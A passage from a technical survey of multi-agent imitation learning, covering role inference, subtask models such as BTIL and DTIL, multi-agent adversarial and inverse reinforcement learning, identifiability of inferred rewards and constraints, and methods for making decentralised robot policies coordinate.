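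*TacSIm* (Wen, Wang and Wang, 2026) proposes numerical measures for this kind of comparison, using 38,913 five-second clips reconstructed from broadcasts of 140 Premier League matches. One score measures how much the squares of the pitch occupied by the imitated team overlap with those occupied by the real team. If each team occupies ten squares and they have five in common, the score is 5 ÷ 15 = 0.33. A separate movement score is (cosine similarity + 1) ÷ 2, calculated from which squares the players occupied and how often. Those quantities can't be negative, so a team that never enters any of the right squares still scores 0.5, and a score of 0.6 is close to the minimum.

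Broadcast cameras miss part of the pitch, so a model fills in the players who are off camera, and its training favours coherent formations. The roles a learner infers from these clips may therefore come partly from that model.

It is also unclear how much movement alone reveals about roles. *Entity-Aware Sequence Transduction for Player-Centric Ball Action Spotting* (2026) describes a model that detects which footballer does what with the ball. Removing the role labels that the model normally receives lowered its F1 score, which accounts for both missed detections and false alarms, from 0.736 to 0.569, a larger drop than removing any other component caused. The model's developers suggest that trajectories alone don't reliably reveal roles. However, the model had to pick up roles as a by-product of another task, so a method designed to infer them may do better.

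### When each member has a separate plan

The hidden Markov model in Le and colleagues' method lets a player's role change from one step to the next, but the matching step still assigns each whole trajectory to a single policy. This works for a defender who mostly stays on the left, but less well for a warehouse worker who finishes one subtask and chooses another every minute or so.

Team members can also misjudge each other's choices. *Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning of Team Policies from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2022) gives the example of Alice and Rob, who have to carry boxes that neither can lift alone. If Alice walks to the top box and Rob to the bottom one, each acts sensibly given their own plan, but no box moves. A learner that assumes a shared plan cannot explain this recording well.

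The BTIL method models each team member as having a separate hidden subtask that can change at every step. It keeps one table of how often the member took each action in each state while pursuing each subtask, and another of how often the member switched between subtasks. When a demonstration labels the subtasks, BTIL fills in the tables by counting. Without labels, it splits each count among the subtasks according to their estimated probabilities. If the estimated probability that Alice was heading for the top box is 0.7, her step upwards adds 0.7 to the count for the top box and 0.3 to the count for the bottom one. BTIL then uses the new tables to update the probabilities, and repeats the process until they settle.

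BTIL can use unlabelled demonstrations because a few labelled ones fix what each subtask means. In Seo and Unhelkar's simulations of the box task, adding 180 unlabelled demonstrations to 20 labelled ones reduced the distance between the learned and true policies from 0.07 to 0.04, where 0 means identical. In a clean-up task, where team members should carry separate bags, the distance fell from about 0.20 to 0.05.

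They also recorded 33 people doing both tasks with a computer-controlled partner. The table gives the percentage of steps at which the method inferred the wrong subtask.

| Share of training data with labels | Moving boxes | Cleaning up |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14% | 30% |
| 50% | 16% | 35% |
| 20% | 20% | 42% |
| Random guessing | 72% | 77% |

Cutting the labels by four fifths lowered performance by only 6 percentage points in the box task and 12 in the clean-up task, which is encouraging because labels are expensive. But the experiment made subtasks easier to infer than they would be in ordinary work. Participants chose on the screen which object to go to, and the software then let them pick up only that object. In a real warehouse, people change their minds without telling anyone, or pick up whatever is nearest on the way.

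### Learning subtasks with neural networks

BTIL's tables become impractical in large tasks. The box task fits on a 7 × 7 grid but has about 200,000 combinations of state and subtask. BTIL also evaluates every combination of the members' subtasks, so its computation per step grows with |*X*|²ⁿ for *n* members and |*X*| subtasks.

*Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations*, by the same two researchers, presents its successor, DTIL. DTIL replaces the tables with neural networks and infers each member's subtasks separately, which takes computation proportional to *n*|*X*|². With five members and five subtasks, that is 125 operations per step instead of about 9.8 million. DTIL also allows for members who see only what is near them.

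Each member has two policies. The high-level policy ζ(*x* | *o*, *x*⁻) picks a subtask *x* from the current observation *o* and the previous subtask *x*⁻. The low-level policy π(*a* | *o*, *x*) picks an action *a* that suits the subtask. For a worker who serves two conveyor belts, the high-level policy picks which belt to go to, and the low-level policy picks the movements to get there.

Training uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between inferring the hidden quantities and updating the model. In the inference step, DTIL finds the most probable sequence of subtasks for each recorded trajectory. Suppose a worker who was heading for belt 2 takes two steps left, towards belt 1. Under the current policies, a worker keeps the same subtask with probability 0.9 at each step. A worker steps left with probability 0.8 when heading for belt 1 and 0.2 when heading for belt 2.

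After one step left, the explanation that the worker is still heading for belt 2 has probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the explanation that the worker has switched to belt 1 has probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. DTIL would treat the step as a detour. After a second step left, staying with belt 2 has probability 0.18 × 0.18 = 0.032, and a switch at the first step has probability 0.08 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.058. The switch is now the best explanation, so DTIL relabels the first step as well. It keeps only the best sequence and does not record that the alternative was more than half as likely.

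In the update step, DTIL runs its current policies in the task and compares the result with the newly labelled demonstrations. It trains the policies to match two occupancy measures that include the subtask. The low-level policy is fitted to match ρ(*o*, *a*, *x*), how often each observation, action and subtask occur together, and the high-level policy to match ρ(*o*, *x*, *x*⁻), which covers the choice of subtasks. The paper proves that if both measures match the experts' true ones for every team member, the policies match the experts' too. It also proves that, under fairly strong assumptions about small updates and consistent estimates, the mismatch never grows from one round to the next.

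These proofs don't guarantee that the subtasks are right. DTIL doesn't have access to the experts' true measures, so it estimates them using the labels it has just inferred. Several different sets of subtasks may fit the same recordings, and training can converge to any of them. DTIL also needs an environment to practise in, whereas BTIL learns from recordings alone. The experiments allowed up to 100,000 or 200,000 practice steps, depending on the task, which is reasonable in a simulator but would be slow and possibly dangerous with real robots.

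### Good scores without the right roles

The experiments covered six tasks, with 50 training demonstrations each. In two, a pair of workers serves two or three conveyor belts. The others are moving boxes, rescuing flood victims, and StarCraft II battles with two kinds of army. The most informative baseline is independent learning, which trains each agent with the same underlying algorithm as DTIL but without subtasks, so any difference in performance should come mainly from the subtasks. The first four rows show average reward, and the last two show the percentage of battles won.

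| Task | Experts | Cloning | Independent learning | DTIL | DTIL with 20% labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two belts | 24.1 | 9.6 | 14.7 | 16.8 | 21.6 |
| Three belts | 28.7 | 11.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 | 27.3 |
| Moving boxes | −99 | −150 | −107 | −108 | −99 |
| Flood rescue | 4.6 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| StarCraft, Protoss | 55% | 17% | 47% | 47% | – |
| StarCraft, Terran | 60% | 7% | 47% | 47% | – |

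DTIL clearly beat cloning, and it also beat the two baselines that used adversarial imitation, in which a policy learns to fool a classifier. But without labels it had little advantage over independent learning. Its lead on two belts is uncertain because its results varied widely between runs. In StarCraft it won the same number of battles as independent learning, although it earned somewhat more reward. Labels helped on two belts and with the boxes.

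The StarCraft results can't show that DTIL found real subtasks, because the experts didn't have any. They were ordinary policies trained by reinforcement learning, and DTIL was set to look for three subtasks anyway. Any benefit must have come from the model's extra flexibility.

The paper warns that, because of mode collapse, a high reward doesn't show that the learned team behaves like the experts. In the flood task, for example, independent learning scored 5.6, more than the experts' 4.6. Adding labels lowered DTIL's average from 5.4 to 4.9, closer to the experts' score. A developer who wants the most victims rescued would prefer DTIL without labels, but someone simulating how real rescuers behave might prefer it with them.

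The researchers therefore also measured how accurately the methods inferred the experts' subtasks in new recordings, after training with labels for 20% of the demonstrations. The figures are ranges across the two agents.

| Task | Random guessing | BTIL | DTIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two belts | 50% | – | 75% |
| Three belts | 33% | – | 72–78% |
| Moving boxes | 25% | 90–91% | 78% |
| Flood rescue | 25% | 53–62% | 57–61% |

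BTIL was best at recognising what the box-movers were doing, but its agents scored −150 on that task, no better than plain cloning. The task has about a million possible observations per agent in the form BTIL needs, and 50 demonstrations cover very few of them. New recordings of experts mostly stay close to those few, but BTIL's own agents soon drifted away from them as their errors compounded.

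So independent learning could do the tasks without representing any subtasks, and BTIL could recognise subtasks without being able to do the task. A developer has to test task performance and subtask recognition separately. A robot team that works alone mainly needs to perform the task, but a robot that helps people also needs to recognise what they are trying to do.

For that second use, DTIL's accuracy is still low. In the flood task, one agent alone can rescue the victims at the city hall or the campsite, but both have to work together at the bridges. DTIL was wrong about the current subtask roughly 40% of the time. A robot with that error rate could often wait at a bridge for a colleague who has gone to the campsite. Live use would probably be harder still, because the test gave DTIL the agent's later actions and its own observations, which a robot working beside someone would not have.

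The experts were also artificial. For the conveyor belts, the researchers wrote rules under which a worker keeps a target until the work there runs out or a colleague comes into view, and then picks a target at random. DTIL's high-level policy represents almost exactly this kind of behaviour. Real workers may remember where they have already been or work out who is better placed to go where, and a model that chooses each subtask based only on the current observation and the previous subtask would miss some of that.

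### What an unlabelled role means

Without labels, role numbers are arbitrary. In an extended version of *Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations*, DTIL trained on the three-belt task with no labels. It learned to walk to different belts for different subtasks, but its subtasks 2 and 3 were swapped relative to the experts'. Three subtasks can be numbered in six ways, and all six fit the recordings equally well.

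Swapped subtask numbers do no harm while the learned team works alone, but they become dangerous when someone relies on what they seem to mean. If an operator believes that subtask 2 means the second belt and clears people away from it, the robot will go to the third belt, where people may still be working. A few labelled examples are enough to catch this error.

A model that divides the work differently from people is harder to correct. A method might learn one role for fast movement and one for slow movement, where a coach would distinguish left from right. Renumbering the roles can't fix that, because no learned role corresponds to "left defender". The researchers acknowledge that, without labels, a learner may develop policies that match none of the experts' subtasks. DTIL also needs the number of subtasks in advance. If the true number is four and the developer chooses three, two different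 subtasks have to share a label.

*ExRole* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem for teams of language models that search documents to answer questions. Unlike Le and colleagues, Liu, Han and colleagues have a reward, because they know the correct answers. Their method summarises each turn in past team conversations by 30 measurements of what the agent has done so far, such as how it searches and uses evidence. It then trains a network to predict from these the agent's next action, how useful its future evidence will be and how well the team will do in the end. The method groups turns that the network represents similarly, and each group becomes a role. Fixed rules choose a written instruction for the role, and the agent receives this instruction in later conversations.

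The number of roles can also come from the data. ExRole compares several possible numbers and favors one whose clusters are well separated and stay similar when the analysis is rerun from a different random starting point. Rerunning the analysis would also be a useful check for football or robots. If two training runs on the same recordings group the players differently, at least one hasn't found the true roles. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, because both may make the same mistake.

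On two sets of questions that require combining several documents, the best version of ExRole gave exactly the right answer 31.5% and 50.0% of the time, compared with 20.0% and 42.3% for the best alternative on each set. The alternatives included teams with no roles, handwritten roles, random roles, and ExRole's own roles shuffled. In a separate test on 200 questions, changing the role descriptions without retraining the agents didn't reliably improve their answers. ExRole also trains its agents with a reward for individual turns, so some of its lead may come from that training rather than the roles.

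Shuffling the roles is the most useful of these comparisons for imitation learning. A developer can give each learned agent another agent's role and run the team again. If the score barely changes, the roles did little to divide the work. If it drops, the roles affect behaviour, but they may not be the roles the demonstrators had in mind.

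## Inferring what the agents were trying to achieve

Knowing who held which role doesn't tell a learner what to do in situations missing from the recordings. Suppose recorded walkers always pass each other on the right, and builders then put lockers along one wall. A policy that copies actions may steer one walker straight at the lockers. A learner that has inferred the walkers' goal, such as reaching the far end without touching anyone, can look for a new way to achieve it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers such goals as rewards that would make the recorded behaviour sensible, then trains policies on those rewards.

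Inferring the agents' rewards generalises better than copying their behaviour when the surroundings change but the agents' aims don't. The learner also needs a way to work out new behaviour, such as a simulator to practise in, and the inferred rewards have to be right about situations the recordings don't cover. That last condition is hard to meet with several agents.

### One discriminator or several

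Generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, lies between copying and inferring rewards. A classifier called a discriminator learns to tell recorded steps from the policy's own steps, and the policy earns reward for steps that the discriminator mistakes for recorded ones. Song, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, extended it to groups. In their general version, each agent *i* has a discriminator *D*ᵢ that takes the state and that agent's action and estimates the probability that the step came from the learned policy. The discriminators are trained to maximise, and the policies to minimise,

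E_learned[Σᵢ log *D*ᵢ(*s*, *a*ᵢ)] + E_recorded[Σᵢ log(1 − *D*ᵢ(*s*, *a*ᵢ))].

If all the agents share one reward, a single discriminator can score the whole team's step instead. A third version covers two opponents with exactly opposite rewards.

The choice between separate and shared discriminators matters in the corridor when both walkers in each recorded pair take the same side, right in half the pairs and left in the other half. Learned walkers who choose independently will each go right as often as the real walkers did, so their choices will satisfy separate discriminators even when they clash. A shared discriminator can detect the clash immediately, but separate ones can detect it only later, when the walkers stand in positions that the recordings don't contain.

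In a simulated task where a speaker guides a listener to a landmark, the version with a shared discriminator matched the experts with 200 demonstrations, while cloning fell well short even with 400. Separate discriminators did slightly worse than the shared one in this task, but often did better in competitive games. A developer therefore has to guess how the agents' incentives are related before training starts.

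Song and colleagues also tested learners in conditions that differed from the demonstrations. In the demonstrations, simulated two-legged walkers carried a long plank together over flat ground with heavy weights. The learners had to carry lighter weights over bumps. After 10 demonstrations, cloned teams failed 39.8% of the time and teams trained with the shared discriminator failed 26.2% of the time. But only the discriminator-trained teams had practised on the bumpy ground, so their lower failure rate may owe more to practice than to understanding what the experts wanted.

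The method's theory treats one agent at a time, comparing the experts' occupancy measure with that of a team in which agent *i* uses its learned policy and the others are still experts. Since the experts aren't available to play, the practical algorithm instead uses a team in which every agent follows its learned policy. The paper proves that, without the entropy bonus described below, both comparisons have the same best solution, the experts' own policies. Before training reaches that solution, the two comparisons can differ because each agent is learning with imperfect partners.

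The theorem that connects this comparison to rewards assumes that the inferred rewards have only one equilibrium. That always holds for a single agent that also earns a bonus for the entropy of its choices, but it can easily fail for groups. If two walkers want only to match, then both keeping right, both keeping left and each tossing a coin to pick a side are all Nash equilibria. Song and colleagues' definition selects the equilibrium with the most entropy, which here is the coin toss, and the walkers then clash half the time. So a learner could correctly infer that the walkers want to match and still fail to reproduce what they did.

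### Rewards from noisy choices

A fully trained GAIL discriminator gives every step a probability of one half, so nobody can read a reward from it. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the contest but built the discriminator from a function *f*ᵢ that survives training:

*D*ᵢ = exp(*f*ᵢ) / (exp(*f*ᵢ) + πᵢ(*a*ᵢ | *s*)).

Here *D*ᵢ is the probability that a step was recorded. When *D*ᵢ reaches one half, exp(*f*ᵢ) equals πᵢ, so *f*ᵢ = log πᵢ and still ranks the agent's actions from likely to unlikely.

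That ranking mixes the reward for a step with progress towards later rewards. A bonus for each step towards the door, with an equal penalty for each step back, changes the rewards but not the best route. Yu and colleagues therefore split *f*ᵢ into *g*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) + γ*h*ᵢ(*s*′) − *h*ᵢ(*s*), where *s*′ is the next state and γ discounts later rewards. The *h* terms absorb such bonuses, and *g*ᵢ is the recovered reward. Earlier work showed that, for a single agent, *g* matches the true reward up to a constant under suitable assumptions.

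The method also replaces the Nash equilibrium with one in which agents make mistakes. In this model, the agents take turns revising their actions. Each chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(λ × reward), given what the others are currently doing. With λ = 0 they choose at random, and with a large λ they almost always choose the best action. After many rounds, the frequencies of their joint actions settle into a single distribution, which is the equilibrium. For example, if two walkers get a reward of 1 for choosing the same side and λ = 3, each picks the partner's current side with probability *e*³ ÷ (*e*³ + 1) = 95%. In equilibrium their choices are correlated, with both on the right in 47.6% of encounters, both on the left equally often, and a clash in the rest.

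The joint probabilities are too hard to compute in large games, so training instead multiplies together the probability of each agent's recorded action, given the others' recorded actions. Yu and colleagues prove that this shortcut gives the right answer with unlimited data from such an equilibrium, but it can mislead when the data are one-sided. A walker who gets a reward of 1 for going right, whatever the partner does, also goes right 95% of the time. If every recorded pair went right, the shortcut would give this explanation the same score as a wish to match. The full joint probability would distinguish the two explanations, because both walkers go right in 91% of encounters if each is rewarded for going right, but in only 48% if each wants to match.

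In the experiments, the learners trained on 200 episodes of 50 steps each. When three agents had to cover three landmarks, the experts scored −43.2, the new method −47.5, Song and colleagues' method −52.8 and random play −391.3. On the speaker-and-listener task, both methods came within 1% of the experts.

The recovered rewards were less accurate than the behaviour. In a game where one agent tries to reach a target and an opponent tries to block it, the recovered rewards had an average correlation of 0.694 with the true rewards, compared with 0.445 for the GAIL discriminators. A correlation of 0.694 accounts for about half of the variation in the true reward. It also compares whole trajectories, so it is a poor measure of how well the recovered reward fits one rare action by a partner.

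### What (right, right) leaves open

The corridor shows why good imitation can go with a wrong reward. Suppose the camera only ever records both walkers going right. For this to be an equilibrium, walker 1 must do at least as well by going right as by going left when walker 2 goes right:

*r*₁(right, right) ≥ *r*₁(left, right).

This inequality constrains only two of the four entries in walker 1's reward. The other two determine what walker 1 should do when walker 2 goes left, and the data do not constrain them. In the table, walker 1's action comes first in each pair.

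| What walker 1 wants | (right, right) | (left, right) | (right, left) | (left, left) | Best reply if walker 2 goes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To be on the right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Right, and they clash |
| To match | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Left, and they pass |
| Nothing in particular | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Either |

All three rows fit the recordings perfectly. A robot built on the first row would walk into a visitor who keeps left, and its developers could not have predicted this from the recordings. Copying has the same problem in unvisited states, as Bergerault and colleagues prove. Inferring a reward helps only if something beyond the recordings sets the two free entries correctly.

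Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which rewards can be recovered in principle. In their example, two hunters do best by choosing the same prey, and the learner only sees both choose the stag. One reward that fits makes the stag the best choice whatever the partner does. Another gives each hunter −10 if both switch to the hare, although that is also an equilibrium in the real game. A single agent's reward is ambiguous too, but all of its optimal policies earn the same amount. In a group, the wrong reward can create equilibria that the real game lacks or remove ones that it has.

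Mistakes in the data help, because a walker who sometimes goes left reveals more than one who never does. In the hunting game, one player picks the stag 78% of the time and the other 89%. Freihaut and Ramponi use these rates to correctly recover how much better the stag is when the partner picks the stag (about 3) and how much better the hare is when the partner picks the hare (about 1). This assumes the learner knows that both players have the same payoffs and how noisy each one is.

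Without such knowledge, we can infer from the data only the reward of each action averaged over what the partner usually does. Suppose walker 2 goes right 95% of the time, and walker 1 knows this but can't see each move in advance. If walker 1 gets 2 for matching walker 2, going right is better by 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 2 = 1.8 on average. Now suppose walker 1 doesn't care about matching and gets 1.8 more for going right, whatever walker 2 does. Walker 1 will go right equally often in both cases, so no amount of data from this pair can tell them apart.

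Pairing the person with a different partner can distinguish a matcher from a right-lover. If the new partner goes right half the time, the matcher's advantage from going right falls to zero, while the right-lover's stays at 1.8. Recording the same people with varied partners is therefore more useful than recording more hours of the same pair.

Freihaut and Ramponi also rely on noise to leave the game with a single equilibrium. In their model each player responds to the partner's average behaviour, and getting a single equilibrium in the corridor takes a lot of noise. Suppose walkers get 1 for matching and choose each side with probability proportional to exp(expected reward ÷ 0.25). The game still has three equilibria, in which each walker goes right 98%, 50% or 2% of the time. If the noise is increased by raising the divisor to 0.5, only the 50% equilibrium is left, and the walkers no longer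 coordinate at all.

Stronger assumptions can identify the reward up to a constant. Freihaut and Ramponi show this for two-player zero-sum games in which the reward is a sum of two parts, each depending on one player's action. But requiring the reward to have this form also rules out a preference for coordinating by matching. The rewards for the two matching outcomes would have to add up to the same total as those for the two clashing outcomes, and in the corridor those totals are 2 and 0.

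Rare actions also increase the number of samples that may be needed. The upper bound on this number grows with the inverse fourth power of the rarest action's probability, so halving that probability multiplies the bound by 16.

### Solo behaviour first, then the links

Solving an inverse game means inferring each player's objectives from recorded behaviour, assuming that the players had reached an equilibrium. *Online and offline learning of player objectives from partial observations*, for example, describes a method that recovered simulated drivers' preferred speeds and collision avoidance from noisy data.

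Sun and Murphey (2025), in *Structured Imitation Learning of Interactive Policies through Inverse Games*, split the problem in two. They first treat each person's track as if nobody else were there and train a solo policy on it by ordinary imitation. They then learn a cost *l* that links the agents. Each agent *j* is assumed to choose the policy πⱼ that minimises

Σₖ E[*l*(agent *j*, agent *k*)] + KL(πⱼ ‖ solo policyⱼ),

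where the sum runs over the other agents. The KL divergence measures how far the agent departs from its solo policy, so each agent bends its usual behaviour only as far as the others make worthwhile.

A companion paper, *Inverse Mixed Strategy Games with Generative Trajectory Models* (Sun, Trautman and Murphey, 2025), gives the details. The solo policy generates 100 possible paths for each agent, all with equal weight. The agents then take turns reducing the weight of paths that would probably conflict with the others' paths. Training adjusts the linking cost, a neural network, to bring the reweighted paths closer to what the people actually did.

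In the corridor, suppose each walker's solo policy goes right 60% of the time and a clash costs 2. For walker 1, going right has an expected cost of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and going left has an expected cost of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Multiplying the weights by *e*⁻⁰·⁸ and *e*⁻¹·² raises walker 1's probability of going right to 69%. Walker 2 responds by raising its own to 76%, and further rounds strengthen the agreement. If both start at exactly 50%, the costs are equal and the weights never change. The robot in the experiments followed the average of its weighted paths, so an even split would cause mode-averaging.

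The experiment put five simulated agents at random points on a circle with a radius of 4 metres and sent each to the opposite side. Training used 50 such trials and took 18 minutes. In the tests, a robot replaced one of the agents. The other four ran a standard game solver, which the robot had no information about.

| How the robot chose its path | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| Game solver with everyone's true costs | 0% |
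| Game solver with costs drawn from the true range | 2% |
| Learned solo policy and linking cost | 1% |
| The same, with position errors of about 5 or 10 cm | 2% |
| Learned solo policy only | 8% |
| Game solver that ignores the others | 17% |

The learned version took 0.08 seconds per step, compared with 0.20 for the solver. Sun and Murphey describe 100 test trials, too few to rank methods that differ by one or two collisions, but the gap between 1% and 8% suggests that the linking cost helped prevent collisions. A "collision" here means that the robot came closer to another agent than the solver's agents came to each other, so the 0% in the first row is expected. The robot that ignored everyone had no collision in 83% of trials, presumably because the other four agents kept out of its way. They all assumed that the robot was one of them, and real pedestrians may not make way for it as readily.

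The two stages also overlap, because the solo policy learns from tracks of people who were avoiding each other and so absorbs some of the avoidance. If everyone in the recordings keeps right, a solo policy that keeps right already explains the data, leaving little from which to learn the linking cost. When a robot trained this way meets someone who keeps left, it may behave as described in the first row of the earlier table.

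The equilibrium assumption is also doubtful for people. *Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games* (2021) argues that reaching a Nash equilibrium requires perfect rationality, and proposes an alternative that allows for noisier behavior. People can also act sensibly on mistaken beliefs about what others want, as Siebinga's simulated walkers did when their expectations clashed. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (2025) tries to infer those beliefs too. A learner that ignores them may mistake behavior caused by a misunderstanding for a preference.

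### Limits that the agents never crossed

Some of what people want is better described as a limit, or constraint, than as a reward. For example, a driver doesn't accept a small chance of touching the next car to save a few seconds. A minimum distance between cars is a constraint on both agents at once.

A constraint and a preference can look identical in recordings. Suppose a robot incurs a penalty of *d*² for swerving *d* metres off its straight path, and a constraint requires it to swerve at least 0.7 metres. It swerves by exactly 0.7. A second robot has the same penalty and no constraint, but gains a reward of 1.4 for every metre of swerve. It minimises *d*² − 1.4*d*, so it also swerves by 0.7. If the penalty doubles, the first robot still swerves by 0.7 metres, but the second minimises 2*d*² − 1.4*d* and swerves by 0.35. *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2026) gives a general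 version of the first comparison for a class of games with shared linear constraints. An equilibrium of the constrained game is also an equilibrium of an unconstrained game with an extra term in the objective.

*Constraint Learning in Multi-Agent Dynamic Games from Demonstrations of Local Nash Interactions* (Zhang, Chiu and Chou, 2025) separates the two by assuming that the learner already knows the agents' costs. If a robot could have saved time by passing closer and didn't, some limit must have stopped it. The method finds every value of the limit that is consistent with all the recordings. If these values run from 0.5 to 0.8 metres, a plan that always keeps 0.8 metres is guaranteed to be safe, one that comes within 0.5 metres is certainly unsafe, and anything in between is undecided. The guarantee holds because the true limit is one of the consistent values, so a plan that respects all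 of them respects the true one.

In simulations and tests with ground robots, the method recovered limits on collision, line of sight and proximity, and produced safe plans. A method designed for single agents couldn't fit the recordings accurately, and methods that treated the limits as costs didn't produce safe plans. The guarantee holds only if the learner has the right costs and the right general form of the limit, and if the demonstrators were at a local equilibrium, meaning that none of them could have done better by slightly changing its own path. If they weren't at a local equilibrium, the method can still look for the limit that best fits the data, but the guarantee no longer applies.

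Robots can also learn limits from each other while they work. In *Inverse Safety Filtering*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) consider two robots carrying furniture when only one knows about an obstacle. That robot has a safety filter, which changes its intended action as little as possible to keep clear of the obstacle. If the partner knows what the first robot intended and sees what it did, it can infer the obstacle's direction from the direction of the change, and the distance from the size of the change and the known safety radius. The partner then adds the obstacle to its own filter.

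This works only when the obstacle forces a change. It gets harder when the robots must also stay a fixed distance apart, because the same swerve could come from the obstacle, the formation or both. When both limits are active, there is one more unknown than the equations can determine, so the solution depends partly on the starting guess. Nguyen and colleagues reduce false alarms by ignoring small changes and any that the formation alone explains.

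### When an inferred limit is wrong

Engineers can check a minimum distance in a way that they can't check a cloned policy or a neural-network cost. They can compare 0.7 metres with the robots' braking distance, raise it if it looks too small, and have a filter enforce it whatever the learned policy does. This improves safety only if the distance is right, and an estimate from the recordings can be too large or too small.

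The inferred minimum distance can be too large if the learner mistakes a preference for a rule. People in a wide hall might keep their centres 1.4 metres apart because it is comfortable. A learner that assumes they care only about speed will infer that this distance is required. In a corridor 1.75 metres wide, the centres of two robots 50 centimetres across can be at most 1.25 metres apart when passing, so robots that all follow this limit could never pass each other there, even if the original policies could.

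The inferred minimum distance can be too small if no pair in the recordings came close to the true one. If every pair stayed 2 metres apart with no reason to come nearer, any minimum up to 2 metres fits the recordings, and a method that reports a single best-fitting value might return 0.3 metres. Zhang, Chiu and Chou's guarantee would instead require the full 2 metres, which is cautious but safe.

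Sharing an inferred limit across a fleet makes an error of this kind more dangerous. Suppose either of two approaching robots can keep them apart by itself, and each learns its limit independently, with a 5% chance that the limit is too small. Both limits will be too small in 0.25% of pairs. If the whole fleet uses one inferred limit, there is a 5% chance that every pair is unprotected. *Learning Multi-agent Behaviors from Distributed and Streaming Demonstrations* proves that its learners reach consensus on rewards and constraints, but learners can also reach consensus on a wrong limit. Checking the limit requires evidence from outside the recordings, such as a measured stopping distance or a test in which a partner deliberately comes close.

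Even a correct limit doesn't fully specify how agents should coordinate. For example, two robots that meet head-on can both respect a minimum distance by stopping, but that distance doesn't determine which of them should move first or to which side.

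## Making separate policies choose the same option

Two robots that keep a safe distance still have to choose a side to pass on when they meet. If the demonstrations include passes on both sides, each robot must choose at run time from what it observes, with no common controller to decide for both. Either side works as long as both robots choose the same one.

### Averaging, collapse and independent draws

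A learner can fail even when it has no other agent to agree with. Suppose a robot swerves one metre right (+1) in half of the demonstrations and one metre left (−1) in the other half, from positions that look the same. Many methods train by minimising the squared error between the predicted and recorded actions. Predicting +1 gives an error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, or 2 on average, while predicting 0 gives an error of 1 every time. The best prediction is 0, the average of the two actions, so the robot learns to go straight ahead. This is called mode averaging. Lee, Na and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* that, with squared error, the best policy averages over any choice that depends on something the agent can't observe.

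Mode collapse avoids this, but robots that train separately may collapse to different sides. Two policies that avoid both errors still clash in half of their encounters if they draw independently. Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Master-Mind*, prove that better training can't remove this error. They measure how far the best possible product policy is from the demonstrated joint behaviour, using the KL divergence, and show that the distance equals

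TC(*A* | *X*) + Σᵢ I(*A*ᵢ; *X*₋ᵢ | *X*ᵢ).

Here *X*ᵢ is what agent *i* observes, *X*₋ᵢ is what the others observe, and *X* is all the observations. TC is the total correlation that remains among the actions once every observation is known. The sum measures how much the other agents' observations would help to predict each agent's action. If the agents share their observations, the sum falls to zero, but the total correlation stays the same, which is one bit in the corridor.

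Vyaltsev and colleagues confirmed this using two simulated robots that had to swap ends of a narrow passage, which had one side cell for waiting. The training data consisted of two demonstrations, one of each robot giving way. At the one position where both solutions were still open, three existing methods produced a workable pair of actions in about 50% of samples. All three methods let the robots communicate, but each robot still drew its final action separately.

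### Choosing centrally

The most direct remedy is one program that picks the joint action. Peters, Ferranti and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Diffusion*, train a policy for each robot arm on demonstrations by single arms, and combine the policies only when the arms act. The central program gives each joint action a probability proportional to

exp(−*J*(*s*, *a*) ÷ λ) × *p*₁(*a*₁ | *s*₁) × … × *p*ₙ(*a*ₙ | *s*ₙ),

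where the *p*ᵢ are the solo policies, *J* is a cost that the developer writes, and a smaller λ makes the cost count for more. Suppose two solo policies each pick a side by coin toss and a clash costs 3λ. Each clashing pair then gets *e*⁻³ = 0.05 times the weight of a matching pair, and the chance of a match rises from 50% to 95%.

Two robot arms had to move a cube across a table too wide for either to cross alone. When each arm followed only its own costs, both sometimes reached for the cube at once, which caused collisions and delays. With joint costs and 200 solo demonstrations, the arms succeeded in 88% of simulated runs. A comparable method trained on 200 demonstrations of both arms together succeeded in 54%.

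The coordination in this method comes mainly from the developer's cost function rather than the recordings, so the method suits developers who can specify what counts as a clash. It can only favour joint actions that the solo policies might already produce. It also needs a central program with access to every robot, and Peters and colleagues leave a decentralised version to future work.

### Learning the dependence itself

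A copula is a statistical description of how several quantities vary together, separate from how each varies alone. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning with Copulas*, use one to learn the link between agents from demonstrations. They write the joint policy as

π(*a* | *s*) = π₁(*a*₁ | *s*) × … × πₙ(*a*ₙ | *s*) × *c*(*u*₁, …, *u*ₙ).

Each *u*ᵢ is a rank between 0 and 1 that gives the position of agent *i*'s action among all the actions it might take in that state. In the corridor, a rank below 0.5 means a step to the left and a rank above 0.5 means a step to the right. A product policy has *c* = 1 everywhere. For walkers who always match, *c* is 2 where both ranks are on the same side of 0.5 and 0 elsewhere.

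Training fits the individual policies first, then holds them fixed and fits *c* to the ranks of the recorded actions. To act, the system draws one set of ranks from the copula and converts each agent's rank back into an action.

In simulated robot football, the method predicted actions with an error of 0.221, against 0.311 for the best alternative. This error is a poor measure of coordination, because Wang and colleagues could lower it further by averaging several sampled actions, which is mode averaging. Their likelihood test is more informative because it penalises a model for giving low probability to what the team did. Adding the best copula reduced the penalty from 3.24 to 0.07 in football, and from 8.99 to 1.26 for five particles joined by springs.

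A copula might also still work after one agent is replaced. To simulate a replacement, the researchers doubled one agent's actions, then refitted the individual policies but not the copula. In football, the penalty was 0.11, compared with 0.08 when they refitted everything. With one car following another, it was 0.45, compared with −0.95, so the old copula fitted much less well there.

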